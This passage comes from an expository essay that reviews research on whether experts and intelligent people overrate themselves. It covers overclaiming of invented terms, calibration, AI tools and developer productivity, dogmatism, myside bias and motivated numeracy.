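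Scientists also think well of their own conduct. In *Bounded research ethicality* (2024), Amanda Lindkvist, Lina Koppel and Gustav Tinghög report on a survey of about 11,000 researchers in Sweden. 44% said they followed good research practice better than colleagues in their field, 55% said about as well and 1% said worse. Similarly, 29% said their field followed good practice better than other fields did, and 8% said worse.

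The 44 per cent could all be better than average if a few researchers behave very badly and pull the average down. But hardly anyone admitted to being worse than their colleagues. The worst offenders may have lied, or they may not have responded, since only about a third of those invited did. Honest researchers can also misjudge themselves, because they know the good reasons for their own shortcuts but not for their colleagues'.

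### Predicting whether one's own paper will succeed

Reviewers regularly judge scientists' work, so researchers can compare authors' expectations with the verdicts. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Shortly after the submission deadline, authors estimated the chance that each of their papers would be accepted. The question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, about 21%.

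The median of the survey's 9,907 predictions was a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted only 25.8% of all submissions and 27% of the papers in the survey. In more than 5% of the predictions, the author was certain of acceptance. Authors who gave their paper a chance of up to 35% were about right on average. Above that level, acceptance rates did not rise with the author's prediction, so a paper whose author was 90% sure was no more likely to be accepted than one whose author was 40% sure.

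This made the predictions much less accurate, as measured by Brier scores, where lower is better. If everyone had predicted 25%, roughly the acceptance rate, the average score would have been about 0.19. Men's predictions scored 0.40 and women's 0.44, both much worse than the 0.25 for always predicting 50%. Women were therefore slightly worse calibrated than men, although in many other studies men are the ones who overestimate themselves.

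Authors may have been right about the quality of their papers but wrong to think that reviewers would agree. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes an experiment at the same conference in which two committees separately reviewed the same tenth or so of the submissions. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of these papers, and about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again.

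This makes the predictions harder to defend. Even an author who knew that one committee had accepted her paper should have given it only about a 50% chance with the other. Yet half of the authors, who had no such information, gave their papers at least a 70% chance. Many of them must have underestimated how much luck was involved, overestimated their papers, or both.

Rastogi and colleagues asked people who had submitted several papers to a conference to rank them by scientific contribution. The rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions about a third of the time, and co-authors who ranked the same papers disagreed with one another about as often. When an author's favourite paper is rejected, her co-authors would often have ranked it lower too, so the rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewers didn't understand it.

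Two selection effects could have raised the predictions. Authors made predictions for only 27% of possible author-paper pairs, and optimists may have been keener to take part. Authors are also likely to submit papers they overrate but may keep working on those they underrate, so the submitted papers will include more overrated ones than underrated ones. But authors could have allowed for this, because the acceptance rate they were given applied to papers that other hopeful authors had chosen to submit.

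More eminent authors weren't more overconfident. Authors whom the conference had invited to review papers or supervise reviewers were better calibrated than those it hadn't. The supervisors, who were generally the most senior, were about as well calibrated as the ordinary reviewers. Perhaps reviewing shows researchers how many good papers are rejected. The conference may also invite people with better judgement, or senior researchers may write better papers and so have less room to overestimate their chances.

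### Programmers and AI tools

Programmers can also misjudge how well they are working. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 experienced developers. The developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI tools.

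The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. After finishing the tasks, they thought AI had reduced it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

This was a serious misjudgement, but it isn't clear that the developers were misjudging themselves. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had no personal stake in how fast these developers worked, predicted even larger time savings of nearly 40%. The developers also had no easy way to discover their mistake, because they could time a task done with AI but had to guess how long it would have taken without it.

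The first trial found a slowdown with AI tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial with newer tools later that year and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no saving. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The first trial is still good evidence that skilled programmers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

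*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, by Daniela Fernandes, Steeven Villa and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether technical knowledge makes people overrate themselves. They gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. Participants scored about 3 points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those with higher AI literacy, especially technical knowledge of AI, were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

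The researchers measured AI literacy with a questionnaire designed for non-experts, on which people rated their own knowledge. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether knowing how these systems work makes people trust them less, as one might expect. People who overrate everything about themselves would claim both to understand AI and to have scored high on the logic test, which would produce the same correlation even if real knowledge made no difference. To separate the effect of real knowledge from a general habit of overrating oneself, researchers would need to test people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it.

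### Does technical training itself make people overconfident?

Most of these studies have no comparison group from outside technical work. They show that physicists, engineers and programmers are often too sure of themselves, but so are the economists, executives and security officials who have taken similar tests. To blame technical training, researchers would have to show that technical people are more overconfident than others who are equally able and educated.

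Only two of the studies come close to addressing this question. In the comparison of software staff, technical experts and their colleagues worked on the same problem, and the technical experts did worse. But the study covered 20 people and one project, the groups weren't matched for education, and the project was technical, so it can't show how they would compare on a task that favors neither group.

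The Swedish survey is much larger, and nearly everyone in it had or was working towards a doctorate. Researchers in every field tended to rate their own conduct above their colleagues', most strongly in medicine rather than in engineering or natural science. This counts against the idea that technical people are especially self-satisfied, at least about research ethics. The survey didn't measure whether they are too sure of facts or forecasts.

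Engineers might overrate themselves more than people in other fields do, or less. Engineering students spend years on problems that have one right answer, which might lead them to expect one everywhere. But they also learn to calculate errors, and their bridges and programs fail in ways that are hard to deny, while a historian with a mistaken theory may never face such a failure. Neither argument is worth much without data comparing engineers with people in other fields.

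Even if working engineers were clearly more overconfident than working lawyers, the cause would be uncertain, because confident teenagers might be more likely to choose engineering. A better study would test engineering, law and history students of similar ability at the start and end of their degrees, using questions that none of their courses cover. A gap at the start would suggest that the subjects attract different kinds of people, while any widening by the end would suggest that the training had an effect. Without such a study, the claim that technically trained people are especially prone to overrating themselves remains largely untested.

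## Does expertise lead people to claim knowledge they lack?

Feeling like an expert makes people more likely to overclaim, which means saying they know things that don't exist. Real knowledge seems to make them slightly less likely to do this, but even real experts are bad at noticing which of their answers are wrong.

### Claiming to know invented terms

Tests of overclaiming ask people whether they know about real terms, such as "inflation", and terms the researchers invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". Anyone who claims to know about an invented term must be wrong.

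Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning used this method in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). In one study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms, including three invented ones. People who thought they knew more about finance claimed to know more about the invented terms, regardless of how much they really knew.

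A general tendency to boast doesn't easily explain this overclaiming. People who felt expert in biology, for example, overclaimed specifically in biology, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for people's confidence in their general knowledge. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, also reports that warning participants that some terms were fake made them more cautious overall, but those who felt expert still overclaimed more than the rest.

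To find out whether feeling expert causes overclaiming, the researchers randomly gave people an easy quiz about famous American cities, a hard quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz came away thinking they knew more about geography. They also claimed more knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Some may have been half-remembering the real town of Cashmere in neighbouring Washington, but that wouldn't explain the difference between groups formed at random. (Researchers have used a similar trick to test whether feeling expert makes people dogmatic.)

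The team's explanation is that people rely on a general sense of familiarity when they don't clearly remember a term. Someone who knows the words "metabolic" and "toxin" may feel she has seen "meta-toxin" before, especially if she thinks she is good at biology.

So overclaiming can be an honest mistake. It also seems to have little to do with the unpleasant side of arrogance. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* (Keller, Bieleke and colleagues, 2021) found a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence, but no link with narcissism or the other dark triad traits.

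### Feeling expert and being expert

The 2015 studies showed that people who felt expert were more prone to overclaiming, not that experts are "especially prone" to it, as Fradera's headline has it. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, looked at real knowledge and found across 17 of their own studies that people who knew more about a topic overclaimed less. Comparisons of experts and novices in medicine and developmental psychology supported this, as did an experiment that manipulated people's expertise. The protection was modest, and it was greatest among people who felt expert.

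The hypothetical figures in the table show how both findings can be true of the same people. Each figure is the share of invented terms that one kind of person claims to know.

| | Knows little | Knows a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't feel expert | 20% | 15% |
| Feels expert | 45% | 25% |

Suppose 20 of 100 novices and 80 of 100 real experts feel expert. People who feel expert claim to know 29% of the invented terms on average, compared with 19% for people who don't. But the real experts claim to know 23% and the novices 25%. Knowledge reduces overclaiming in both rows of the table, but it also makes people feel expert, which increases overclaiming and cancels most of the benefit.

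Atir and colleagues also found that knowledgeable people judge terms more automatically. Less knowledgeable people deliberate more, and may talk themselves into thinking they recognise a term. In research Dunning described in the October 2025 talk printed in Patton and Dunning, people who scored higher on a science quiz were somewhat better at recognising true scientific statements, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones.

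Real experts still overclaim. In *WSB’s Stav Atir Explains Why We Claim to Know the Unknowable*, Malina (2025) reports that about 39% of physicians in one study claimed to know at least one invented medical term. That figure depends on how many invented terms the physicians saw. If each physician had a 5% chance of claiming any one term, about 40% would claim at least one in a list of ten.

In seven later studies, the same team found that people claimed more knowledge of invented terms when these appeared among familiar ones. For example, people were more likely to claim to know the "rule of dividend yield" when it appeared beside "bond" and "debt" than beside "hurdle rate", according to *New article in OBHDP (March 19th, 2025)*, a notice from the journal that published the work. Recognising the real terms made people feel knowledgeable, so they assumed they knew the others. This could affect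 experts especially, because they recognise nearly every real term in their field.

### After an introductory course

Teaching people a little about a subject can make them more likely to claim knowledge they lack. In a study described in Dunning's talk, students in a psychology and law class rated their knowledge of several legal concepts at the start and end of the semester. The researchers had invented the concepts, but by the end 83% of the students claimed some knowledge of them, far more than in a comparison class.

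A student might reasonably claim "some knowledge" of an unfamiliar term on a list about her own course, supposing that she missed it in a lecture or forgot it. This can't fully explain the results, because Atir and Dunning found similar ones with stricter tests in *Learning More Than You Can Know* (2025). After an introductory finance class, students were more confident than a comparison class that they could answer questions about invented finance terms, even when the researchers gave them an incentive. The psychology and law students were still overclaiming more than their comparison class two years later.

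Students choose their classes, so those who took finance might have differed from the others already. Atir and Dunning therefore randomly assigned other people to a short introduction to GPS or to an unrelated topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material that the training hadn't covered, even after the researchers adjusted for their test results.

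According to Atir and Dunning, the training led people to claim knowledge they lacked because it made them feel more expert and gave them enough understanding to imagine what an unfamiliar term might mean. For example, someone who has just learned that GPS receivers time signals from satellites can think of a plausible meaning for almost any phrase containing "signal".

These results seem to conflict with the 2024 finding that knowledge protects people. A possible explanation is that a first course raises people's opinion of their knowledge faster than it raises the knowledge itself. In the table above, that would move a student from 20% to 45%, and years of further study would then bring her down to 25%. To test this guess, researchers would have to follow the same students from their first course into their careers.

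### Confidence in wrong answers

Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested whether experts are less confident when they are wrong. They gave experts and non-experts questions about climate science, psychological statistics or investment, and asked how sure they were of each answer.

One of the questions Dinerstein (2024) gives in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’* is whether a result of p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis, usually the assumption that there is no real effect, has a 3% chance of being true. The correct answer is no, because p = 0.03 means that results at least this extreme would occur 3% of the time if the null hypothesis were true. A psychologist who learned the wrong definition may be surer of the wrong answer than someone who has never studied statistics and knows she is guessing.

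Experts were less overconfident than non-experts overall, and more confident when they were right. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, says experts were less overconfident overall because they got more answers right.

| | Answers right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
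|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 90% | 75% | 87% | 7 points |
| Non-expert | 60% | 75% | 70% | 73% | 13 points |

This expert is better calibrated than the non-expert, and her confidence differs more between right and wrong answers. But she is also more confident in her wrong answers than the non-expert is.

Experts' greater confidence in their wrong answers isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose an expert is 90% sure of every answer and gets 90% right, while a non-expert guesses at true-or-false questions, says she is 50% sure and gets half right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the expert is 90% sure of her mistakes and the non-expert only 50%. Experts have good reason to be confident in their answers, including the wrong ones they can't spot. The two groups may also get different questions wrong, since experts will get most of the easy ones right.

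A more serious criticism is that experts did little better than non-experts on Murphy's Resolution, a measure of how much the chance of being right varies with stated confidence. If an expert's resolution is low, her "95% sure" isn't much more reliable than her "75% sure", so a client can't use her confidence to decide which advice to double-check. But the comparison may be unfair to experts, because the highest possible resolution is the share of answers that are right multiplied by the share that are wrong, which is 0.16 for the expert in the table and 0.24 for the non-expert. An expert with the same unadjusted score as a non-expert has therefore come closer to her maximum.

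According to Dinerstein, the experts' advantage in calibration disappeared when Han and Dunning adjusted for question difficulty, and experts then appeared more overconfident than non-experts. People tend to be more overconfident about hard questions, and the same question is usually easier for an expert. The unadjusted result is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust her own opinion or an expert's, because both would be answering the same question. The adjusted result matters more for the hard cases that experts are often paid to handle. It resembles the finding that IT professionals' ranges contained the correct answer no more often in their own subject than outside it.

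Dinerstein mentions that one possible cause is education, which rewards people for showing what they know. If an exam doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers, a student should never leave a question blank. After many years of such exams, she has had far more practice at giving answers than at saying "I don't know".

### Forgetting what one used to know

Experts may also overrate how well they can explain their subject. Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked people how well they could explain various topics and then had them write full explanations. Many were surprised by how little they could say. Better-educated people accurately judged their understanding of everyday topics but overrated their ability to explain topics related to what they had studied in depth.

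Fisher and Keil argue that people don't realise how much detail they have forgotten. Someone who took a biology degree ten years ago remembers that she once understood photosynthesis, and may not notice that she can no longer describe the steps until she tries. But Fisher and Keil counted people with a bachelor's degree as experts. A plant biologist who teaches photosynthesis every year has had less chance to forget it, so the result may apply more to graduates than to working specialists.

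Psychologists in Gothenburg tested the saying that the more you know, the more you realise you don't know, and found that academics claimed to know more of their discipline than students did. They surveyed 380 academics with doctorates and 401 students, mostly in their first year, in history, medicine, physics and psychology. In one of the two surveys, participants estimated how much they knew of everything there is to know in various areas of their discipline, including things nobody has discovered yet. The academics said 26% on average and the students 16%. The other survey asked how much participants did *not* know, and again the academics claimed to know more.

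That counts against the saying, but it doesn't show that the academics are arrogant. They surely know more than first-year students, and nobody can check what percentage of all possible physics a person knows. The academics were also less inclined than the students to believe that scientists can eventually find the truth about almost everything.

### Judging other people's fields

In *Epistemic trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses experts who pass judgment on questions outside their own field. They may lack specialists' evidence or the skill to interpret it. They may also be unaware of what they lack, much as Kruger and Dunning's students couldn't see their own grammatical mistakes. An expert who claims that her skills carry over to another field needs some reason to think so besides her success in her own.

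Many important questions cross several fields. Whether to close schools during an epidemic, for example, depends on medicine, education and economics, and hardly anyone is expert in all three. Ballantyne concludes that people should be more modest about their answers to such questions, but not that experts should keep quiet about everything outside their field.

Nobel laureates are the best-known examples. The chemist Linus Pauling promoted large doses of vitamin C to treat colds and cancer. Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize for inventing a way of copying DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS. Dinerstein cites both in his article on Han and Dunning's research, but that research tested experts within their own fields, so it can't explain mistakes outside them. A few famous cases also can't show whether laureates are more likely than other scientists to hold such views, because the odd opinions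 of little-known scientists don't make the news.

The little evidence available suggests that most experts don't think their expertise extends to everything. The Gothenburg academics put their knowledge of the other three disciplines at about 8%, much the same as the students did (9%). Physicists with doctorates claimed to know only 4.5% of the other disciplines, as did the historians, despite physicists' reputation for thinking they can solve other fields' problems. Atir and colleagues' 2015 finding that people overclaim mainly in subjects where they feel expert is consistent with this. But neither study tested neighbouring fields, where experts may be more tempted to claim knowledge they lack. For example, an economist might be more willing to correct a sociologist than a physicist.

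Outsiders are sometimes right, despite Ballantyne's warning. The extinction of the dinosaurs had been a subject for palaeontologists, but in 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez helped to show that an asteroid had struck the Earth at the time it happened. Pauling also made a major contribution to medicine in 1949, when his team showed that sickle cell anaemia comes from an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A rule that chemists should stay out of medicine would have prevented both that discovery and the vitamin C campaign.

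Successful outsiders are as unrepresentative as mistaken laureates, because people remember the physicist who was right about the dinosaurs and forget those who sent palaeontologists worthless theories. Still, both of these outsiders brought a method that the field lacked and worked with someone who knew the field. Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, measured unusual amounts of the metal iridium in a layer of clay. Pauling's team, which included Harvey Itano, who had trained as a doctor, compared haemoglobin from patients and healthy people.

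## Are intelligent and educated people less dogmatic?

More intelligent people tend to score slightly lower on dogmatism questionnaires, though most of the evidence is about fifty years old. But they favour evidence for their own side about as much as other people do. One famous experiment suggested that skill with numbers increases this bias on political questions, but most later tests haven't supported that.

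### Dogmatism scales and ability tests

For decades most researchers measured dogmatism with the D Scale, which the psychologist Milton Rokeach published in 1960. People score higher the more strongly they agree with a list of statements. But some people agree with almost any statement, so they will look dogmatic even if they aren't. If less able people do this more often, the scale will exaggerate the link between dogmatism and low ability.

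Bob Altemeyer designed a newer questionnaire, the DOG Scale, to replace it. Agreeing with half of its statements, such as "My opinions are right and will stand the test of time", raises the dogmatism score, and agreeing with the other half lowers it. In *Dogmatic Behavior Among Students* (2002), Altemeyer tested whether high scorers really refuse to reconsider their beliefs. Students who believed that the Bible contains no errors or contradictions read the four Gospels' differing accounts of the resurrection of Jesus. The highest scorers still insisted there were no contradictions, while lower scorers admitted there were. So the scale predicted stubbornness even among people who started with the same belief.

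The best summary of the link between intelligence and dogmatism is *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015). It includes 13 samples, totalling 2,135 people, who took both an ability test and a dogmatism scale. The average correlation was −.17, and the true average plausibly lies between −.25 and −.09. With a correlation of −.17, about 45 of every 100 people with above-median ability would be above the median for dogmatism.

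Twelve of the 13 samples date from 1962 to 1979, and most participants were at school or university. The only sample made up entirely of adults over 27 was a group of 79 industrial managers, in which the abler managers were *more* dogmatic (.29). Onraet and colleagues treat this result as an outlier, and one small study is weak evidence against a dozen others. But the popular claim that clever people are arrogant is mostly about established adults, and this meta-analysis includes very few of them.

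The meta-analysis also counts dogmatism as a right-wing attitude because dogmatic people resist change. This classification is questionable because later research has found high dogmatism on both the far left and the far right. Ability had a stronger correlation with authoritarianism (−.30) than with dogmatism. Authoritarianism involves submitting to authority and punishing people who break with convention. Someone can be dogmatic without doing either, so the −.30 shouldn't be read as the correlation between ability and dogmatism.

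A more recent paper, *The Negative Relationship between Reasoning and Religiosity Is Underpinned by a Bias*, used the strength of people's religious belief as a substitute for dogmatism. The group it classed as most dogmatic scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on a set of cognitive tests than the least dogmatic group, a gap of about four IQ points. However, the scale ran from "absolute certainty" to "atheist", so an atheist who was absolutely certain that there is no God would have counted as one of the least dogmatic people in the study. The result is therefore about religious belief rather than how firmly people hold whatever they believe.

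### What happens at university

Education might make people less dogmatic, or less dogmatic people might stay in education longer. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to separate these explanations. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Joshua Isen and colleagues asked 2,769 young people from Minnesota, at ages 17, 24 and 29, about their respect for traditional authority and strict moral standards.

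At 17, intelligence was unrelated to traditional attitudes, and the teenagers who later went to college were slightly more traditional than the rest. During their twenties, the college-goers became less traditional, and the most intelligent of them changed most. People who never went to college became slightly more traditional, regardless of intelligence.

These students changed their minds, so they weren't thoroughly dogmatic, but the questionnaire measured their beliefs rather than their willingness to revise them. A student who replaces her parents' certainties with her professors' may be just as dogmatic as before. Isen's team suggest a similar possibility, that intelligent students may simply be better at recognising which views carry prestige. The study also can't show that college caused the change, because people who skip college tend to marry and have children earlier, which might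 make them more traditional.

### Dogmatic people and flickering dots

People often have strong reasons to defend their political or religious beliefs, so it is hard to tell whether a dogmatic person is unable or unwilling to see that she might be wrong. Researchers at University College London tried to avoid this problem by using a task that people had little reason to care about.

Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, showed people two squares filled with flickering dots and asked which contained more. After each of 60 choices, participants rated how likely they were to be right, and they earned more if their ratings matched their results. The researchers also used questionnaires about politics to give each participant a score for rigid beliefs and intolerance of opposing opinions. They tested 381 Americans, then repeated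 the study with another 417.

More dogmatic people were no less accurate at judging the dots, and they weren't clearly more confident. But their metacognitive sensitivity was lower, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right. For example, two people could each get 70 of 100 choices right and be 70% confident on average, but only one of them might be more confident when right than when wrong.

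| | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Average confidence overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less dogmatic | 79% | 49% | 70% |
| More dogmatic | 73% | 63% | 70% |

Neither person is overconfident on average, but the less dogmatic one is much better at sensing when she has made a mistake.

The real difference was much smaller than in this example. The standardised coefficients, which can be read roughly like correlations, were −.12 in the first sample and −.13 in the second, so dogmatism and metacognitive sensitivity shared only about 1% of their variation. Of 100 people with above-median metacognitive sensitivity, about 46 would still be above the median for dogmatism.

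In a second task, participants saw another set of dots after choosing and before rating their confidence. The new dots always pointed to the right answer, so they should have made people surer of correct choices and less sure of wrong ones. Dogmatic people gained as much confidence as anyone else when they were right, but lost less when they were wrong (−.15 and −.10). In the mathematical model that best explained this, more dogmatic people favor an option more strongly just because they have chosen it.

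Some of the same researchers then tested whether dogmatic people look for information when they need it (Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues, 2020, *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*). They again used dots, with samples of 370 and 364 Americans. After an initial choice, participants could give up 5 or 20 points to see a clearer version of the same picture. They then made a final choice, which earned 100 points if correct.

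Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points and a second look costs 20. If someone is 60% sure of her first choice and would be right 85% of the time after a second look, she should pay for it, because her expected score rises from 60 to 65 after the fee. If she is already 85% sure and a second look would raise this only to 93%, she should decline, because paying would lower her expected score from 85 to 73. It therefore makes sense to buy information only when unsure.

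More dogmatic people started out about as accurate and confident as everyone else, but they bought less information, and their decisions to buy depended less on how sure they were. The gap was widest when they were unsure, which is when information was most useful. As a result, their final choices were slightly less accurate and they earned slightly less. The effect was again small, with a coefficient of −.12 across both samples, or just over 1% of the variation.

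### Why this isn't the same as overconfidence

These experiments suggest that people can be dogmatic without overrating their own judgement. A dogmatic person may know that she is right about 70% of the time, but have trouble telling which of her answers are wrong and little inclination to find out. Calibration training, which mostly makes people less sure of everything, wouldn't help her find her mistakes.

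The evidence for this separation is less clear than it looks, though. In both of Rollwage and colleagues' samples, more dogmatic people were slightly more overconfident, with a coefficient of .07. That could easily be due to chance, but it isn't far below the .12 that they count as a real effect. The later experiments support the separation more clearly, because the coefficient for confidence was −.03 both times.

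On Binnendyk and Pennycook's blurred-image task, however, dogmatic people did show more unfounded confidence. The difference may come from feedback. People doing that task could hardly tell how well they had done, while Rollwage and colleagues' participants made 120 practice choices before the main task and learned after each one whether they were right, so they had a good idea of their ability. Perhaps dogmatic people overrate themselves until they see their results.

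Equal accuracy doesn't show that dogmatic and open-minded people are equally able, either. The researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person until that person got about 71% of the choices right, so someone who was worse at judging the dots would have seen easier pictures and scored about the same as everyone else. They did this because it is easier to compare people's insight when they make the same number of mistakes, but it removes most of any difference in skill from the scores.

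Other research suggests there may be such a difference. *The cognitive and perceptual correlates of ideological attitudes* (2021) used 37 cognitive tasks and 22 personality questionnaires, and found that more dogmatic people were more impulsive and slower to build up evidence from what they saw. Someone who takes in evidence slowly but decides quickly will often decide with too little evidence. None of the dot experiments included an intelligence test, so they can't show whether intelligent people are better at noticing their mistakes.

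### Favouring one's own side

Dogmatism scales rely on people's own descriptions of how they treat their beliefs in general, while researchers who study myside bias observe how people handle evidence on a particular question. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the research on myside bias in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence.

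In one of their experiments, some American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in another car in a crash, and that the US was considering a ban. About 78% supported the ban. Other students read that Germany was considering a ban on an equally dangerous American car, the Ford Explorer, and only about 51% thought Germany should go ahead. The gap of 27 points shows how much the students favoured their own country. Students with high scores on the SAT, the American university admission test, showed about as large a gap as those with low scores.

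This is surprising, because intelligent people do better on many other tests of reasoning. One explanation is that people are in effect told to set their opinions aside in most reasoning problems, and more intelligent people are better at doing so once they realise they should. In the car experiment, each student saw only one version, so she had no warning that her nationality might be affecting her answer. Intelligence may help people correct a bias they have noticed without making them more likely to notice it.

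Education may do more than intelligence to make people less one-sided. In 2003, Toplak and Stanovich asked 112 university students to give arguments for and against their own position on several public issues. The students produced many more arguments for their own side, and those with higher cognitive ability were no more balanced. But students who had spent longer at university were somewhat more balanced, even after the researchers allowed for age and ability. Perhaps students learn to consider objections because they lose marks for ignoring them. One-sided students may also drop out sooner, which the study can't rule out because it didn't follow the same people from year to year.

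The same study found that students who were very one-sided on one issue weren't especially one-sided on the others. This makes it harder to describe people as biased in general, rather than biased about particular beliefs. Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025) offer a possible reason in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*. When people come to see an issue as a matter of right and wrong, they tend to treat their view as an absolute truth and lose interest in information that might correct it. A chemist might readily abandon a theory about catalysts but refuse to consider arguments against her views on animal testing.

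Sternberg and Hayes (2025), in *Why Critical Thinking Can and Often Does Fail Us*, also argue that people can fall in love with ideas as they do with other people, and that they often think much less critically than they could. They cite Robert McNamara, a US defence secretary with a reputation for brilliance, who by their account kept advocating the Vietnam War after it was failing badly. Such examples show that high intelligence doesn't prevent stubbornness. They can't show whether intelligent people are stubborn more or less often than others, because stubborn people of average intelligence are rarely written about.

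### Seeing bias in other people

Even when people know about a bias, most think that others are more prone to it than they are, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several common biases, including myside bias, to students and asked them how likely they and the average student were to show each one.

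The students generally rated themselves as less biased than the average student. This blind spot was no smaller, and if anything slightly larger, among those with higher cognitive ability. This is one of the few results that seem to support the popular view of clever people.

However, abler people are less prone to some of these biases. If a student with a very high test score says she is less likely than the average student to make a certain mistake about probabilities, she may be right. Calling this a blind spot assumes that she is no better than average. Calling a confident student arrogant similarly assumes that her ideas are no better than her classmates'. This reasoning doesn't apply to myside bias, though, because abler people show about as much of it as anyone else. West and colleagues also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

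The link with intelligence may not be reliable. In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Irene Scopelliti and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure the blind spot and found that it was largely unrelated to intelligence. But people with a larger blind spot paid less attention to other people's advice. Thinking oneself unusually free of bias may therefore be a better sign of closed-mindedness than intelligence is.

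### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known evidence that ability can make bias worse comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), which examines why Americans still disagree about questions such as gun control despite plenty of evidence. One possible explanation is that many people can't understand the evidence, in which case people who are good with numbers should disagree less. Another is that people interpret evidence to suit their political group, and skill with numbers might only help them do it better.

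The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. Some participants then saw the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who didn't | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. Patients did better without the cream. Of the 128 who didn't use it, 107 (84%) got better, compared with 223 of the 298 who did (75%). Looking only at the raw numbers can lead people to conclude that the cream works, because 223 is the biggest number in the table, but more patients used the cream than didn't.

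Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about gun control. The rows were cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up. With the numbers arranged as above, crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one, so the table suggests that the ban made things worse. For half the participants in each group, the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer and made the cream or the ban appear to work.

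Most people got the skin cream problem wrong, but more numerate people did much better. On the gun ban problem, liberal Democrats were more likely to be right when the numbers showed that the ban had reduced crime, and conservative Republicans were more likely to be right when the numbers showed that it hadn't.

This gap was wider among highly numerate people. Those whose politics fitted the correct answer were about 45 percentage points more likely to give it than those whose politics didn't, compared with about 25 points among people with low numeracy. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people work through the numbers only when they dislike the easy answer.

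The two gaps differ by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 16, so the true difference could be quite small. Highly numerate people also weren't worse at the problem than everyone else. Their skill helped them a good deal when the correct answer suited their politics, but much less when it didn't.

### Do other studies find the same thing?

Most attempts to repeat the result have found that people favour answers that suit their politics, but not that numerate people do so more.

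Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman reported in 2017 that they could not reproduce the effect of numeracy. When they made participants consider both ways of reading the table before answering, numerate people were more likely than others to choose a correct answer that contradicted their beliefs. So people may go wrong because they stop thinking once they have an answer they like, rather than because they reject a better argument when they see it.

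Thérèse Lind and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,015 Swedish adults, using a table about whether taking in refugees affected crime. People strongly attached to their nation were 18 points more likely than people with a global outlook to answer correctly when the table linked refugees to more crime, and 20 points less likely when it linked them to less crime. But people with higher numeracy were less biased, the opposite of the American result. In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication, with methods and predictions set out in advance. They also found no clear sign that numeracy increased the bias.

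The strongest test may be *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023), by Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand, who used a large random sample of the US population. Numeracy is therefore unlikely to make political bias much worse in general, but none of these studies suggests that numeracy reliably removes the bias either.

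### Loyalty or prior belief?

Even if the original result had held up, it wouldn't prove that numerate people were protecting their political identity. Liberals and conservatives also have different beliefs about whether gun control works, which they may have formed honestly from what they had read and heard. Someone with such a belief has a reason to double-check a table that seems to contradict it. If a table appeared to show that smokers live longer than non-smokers, most people would rightly suspect they had misread it and check.

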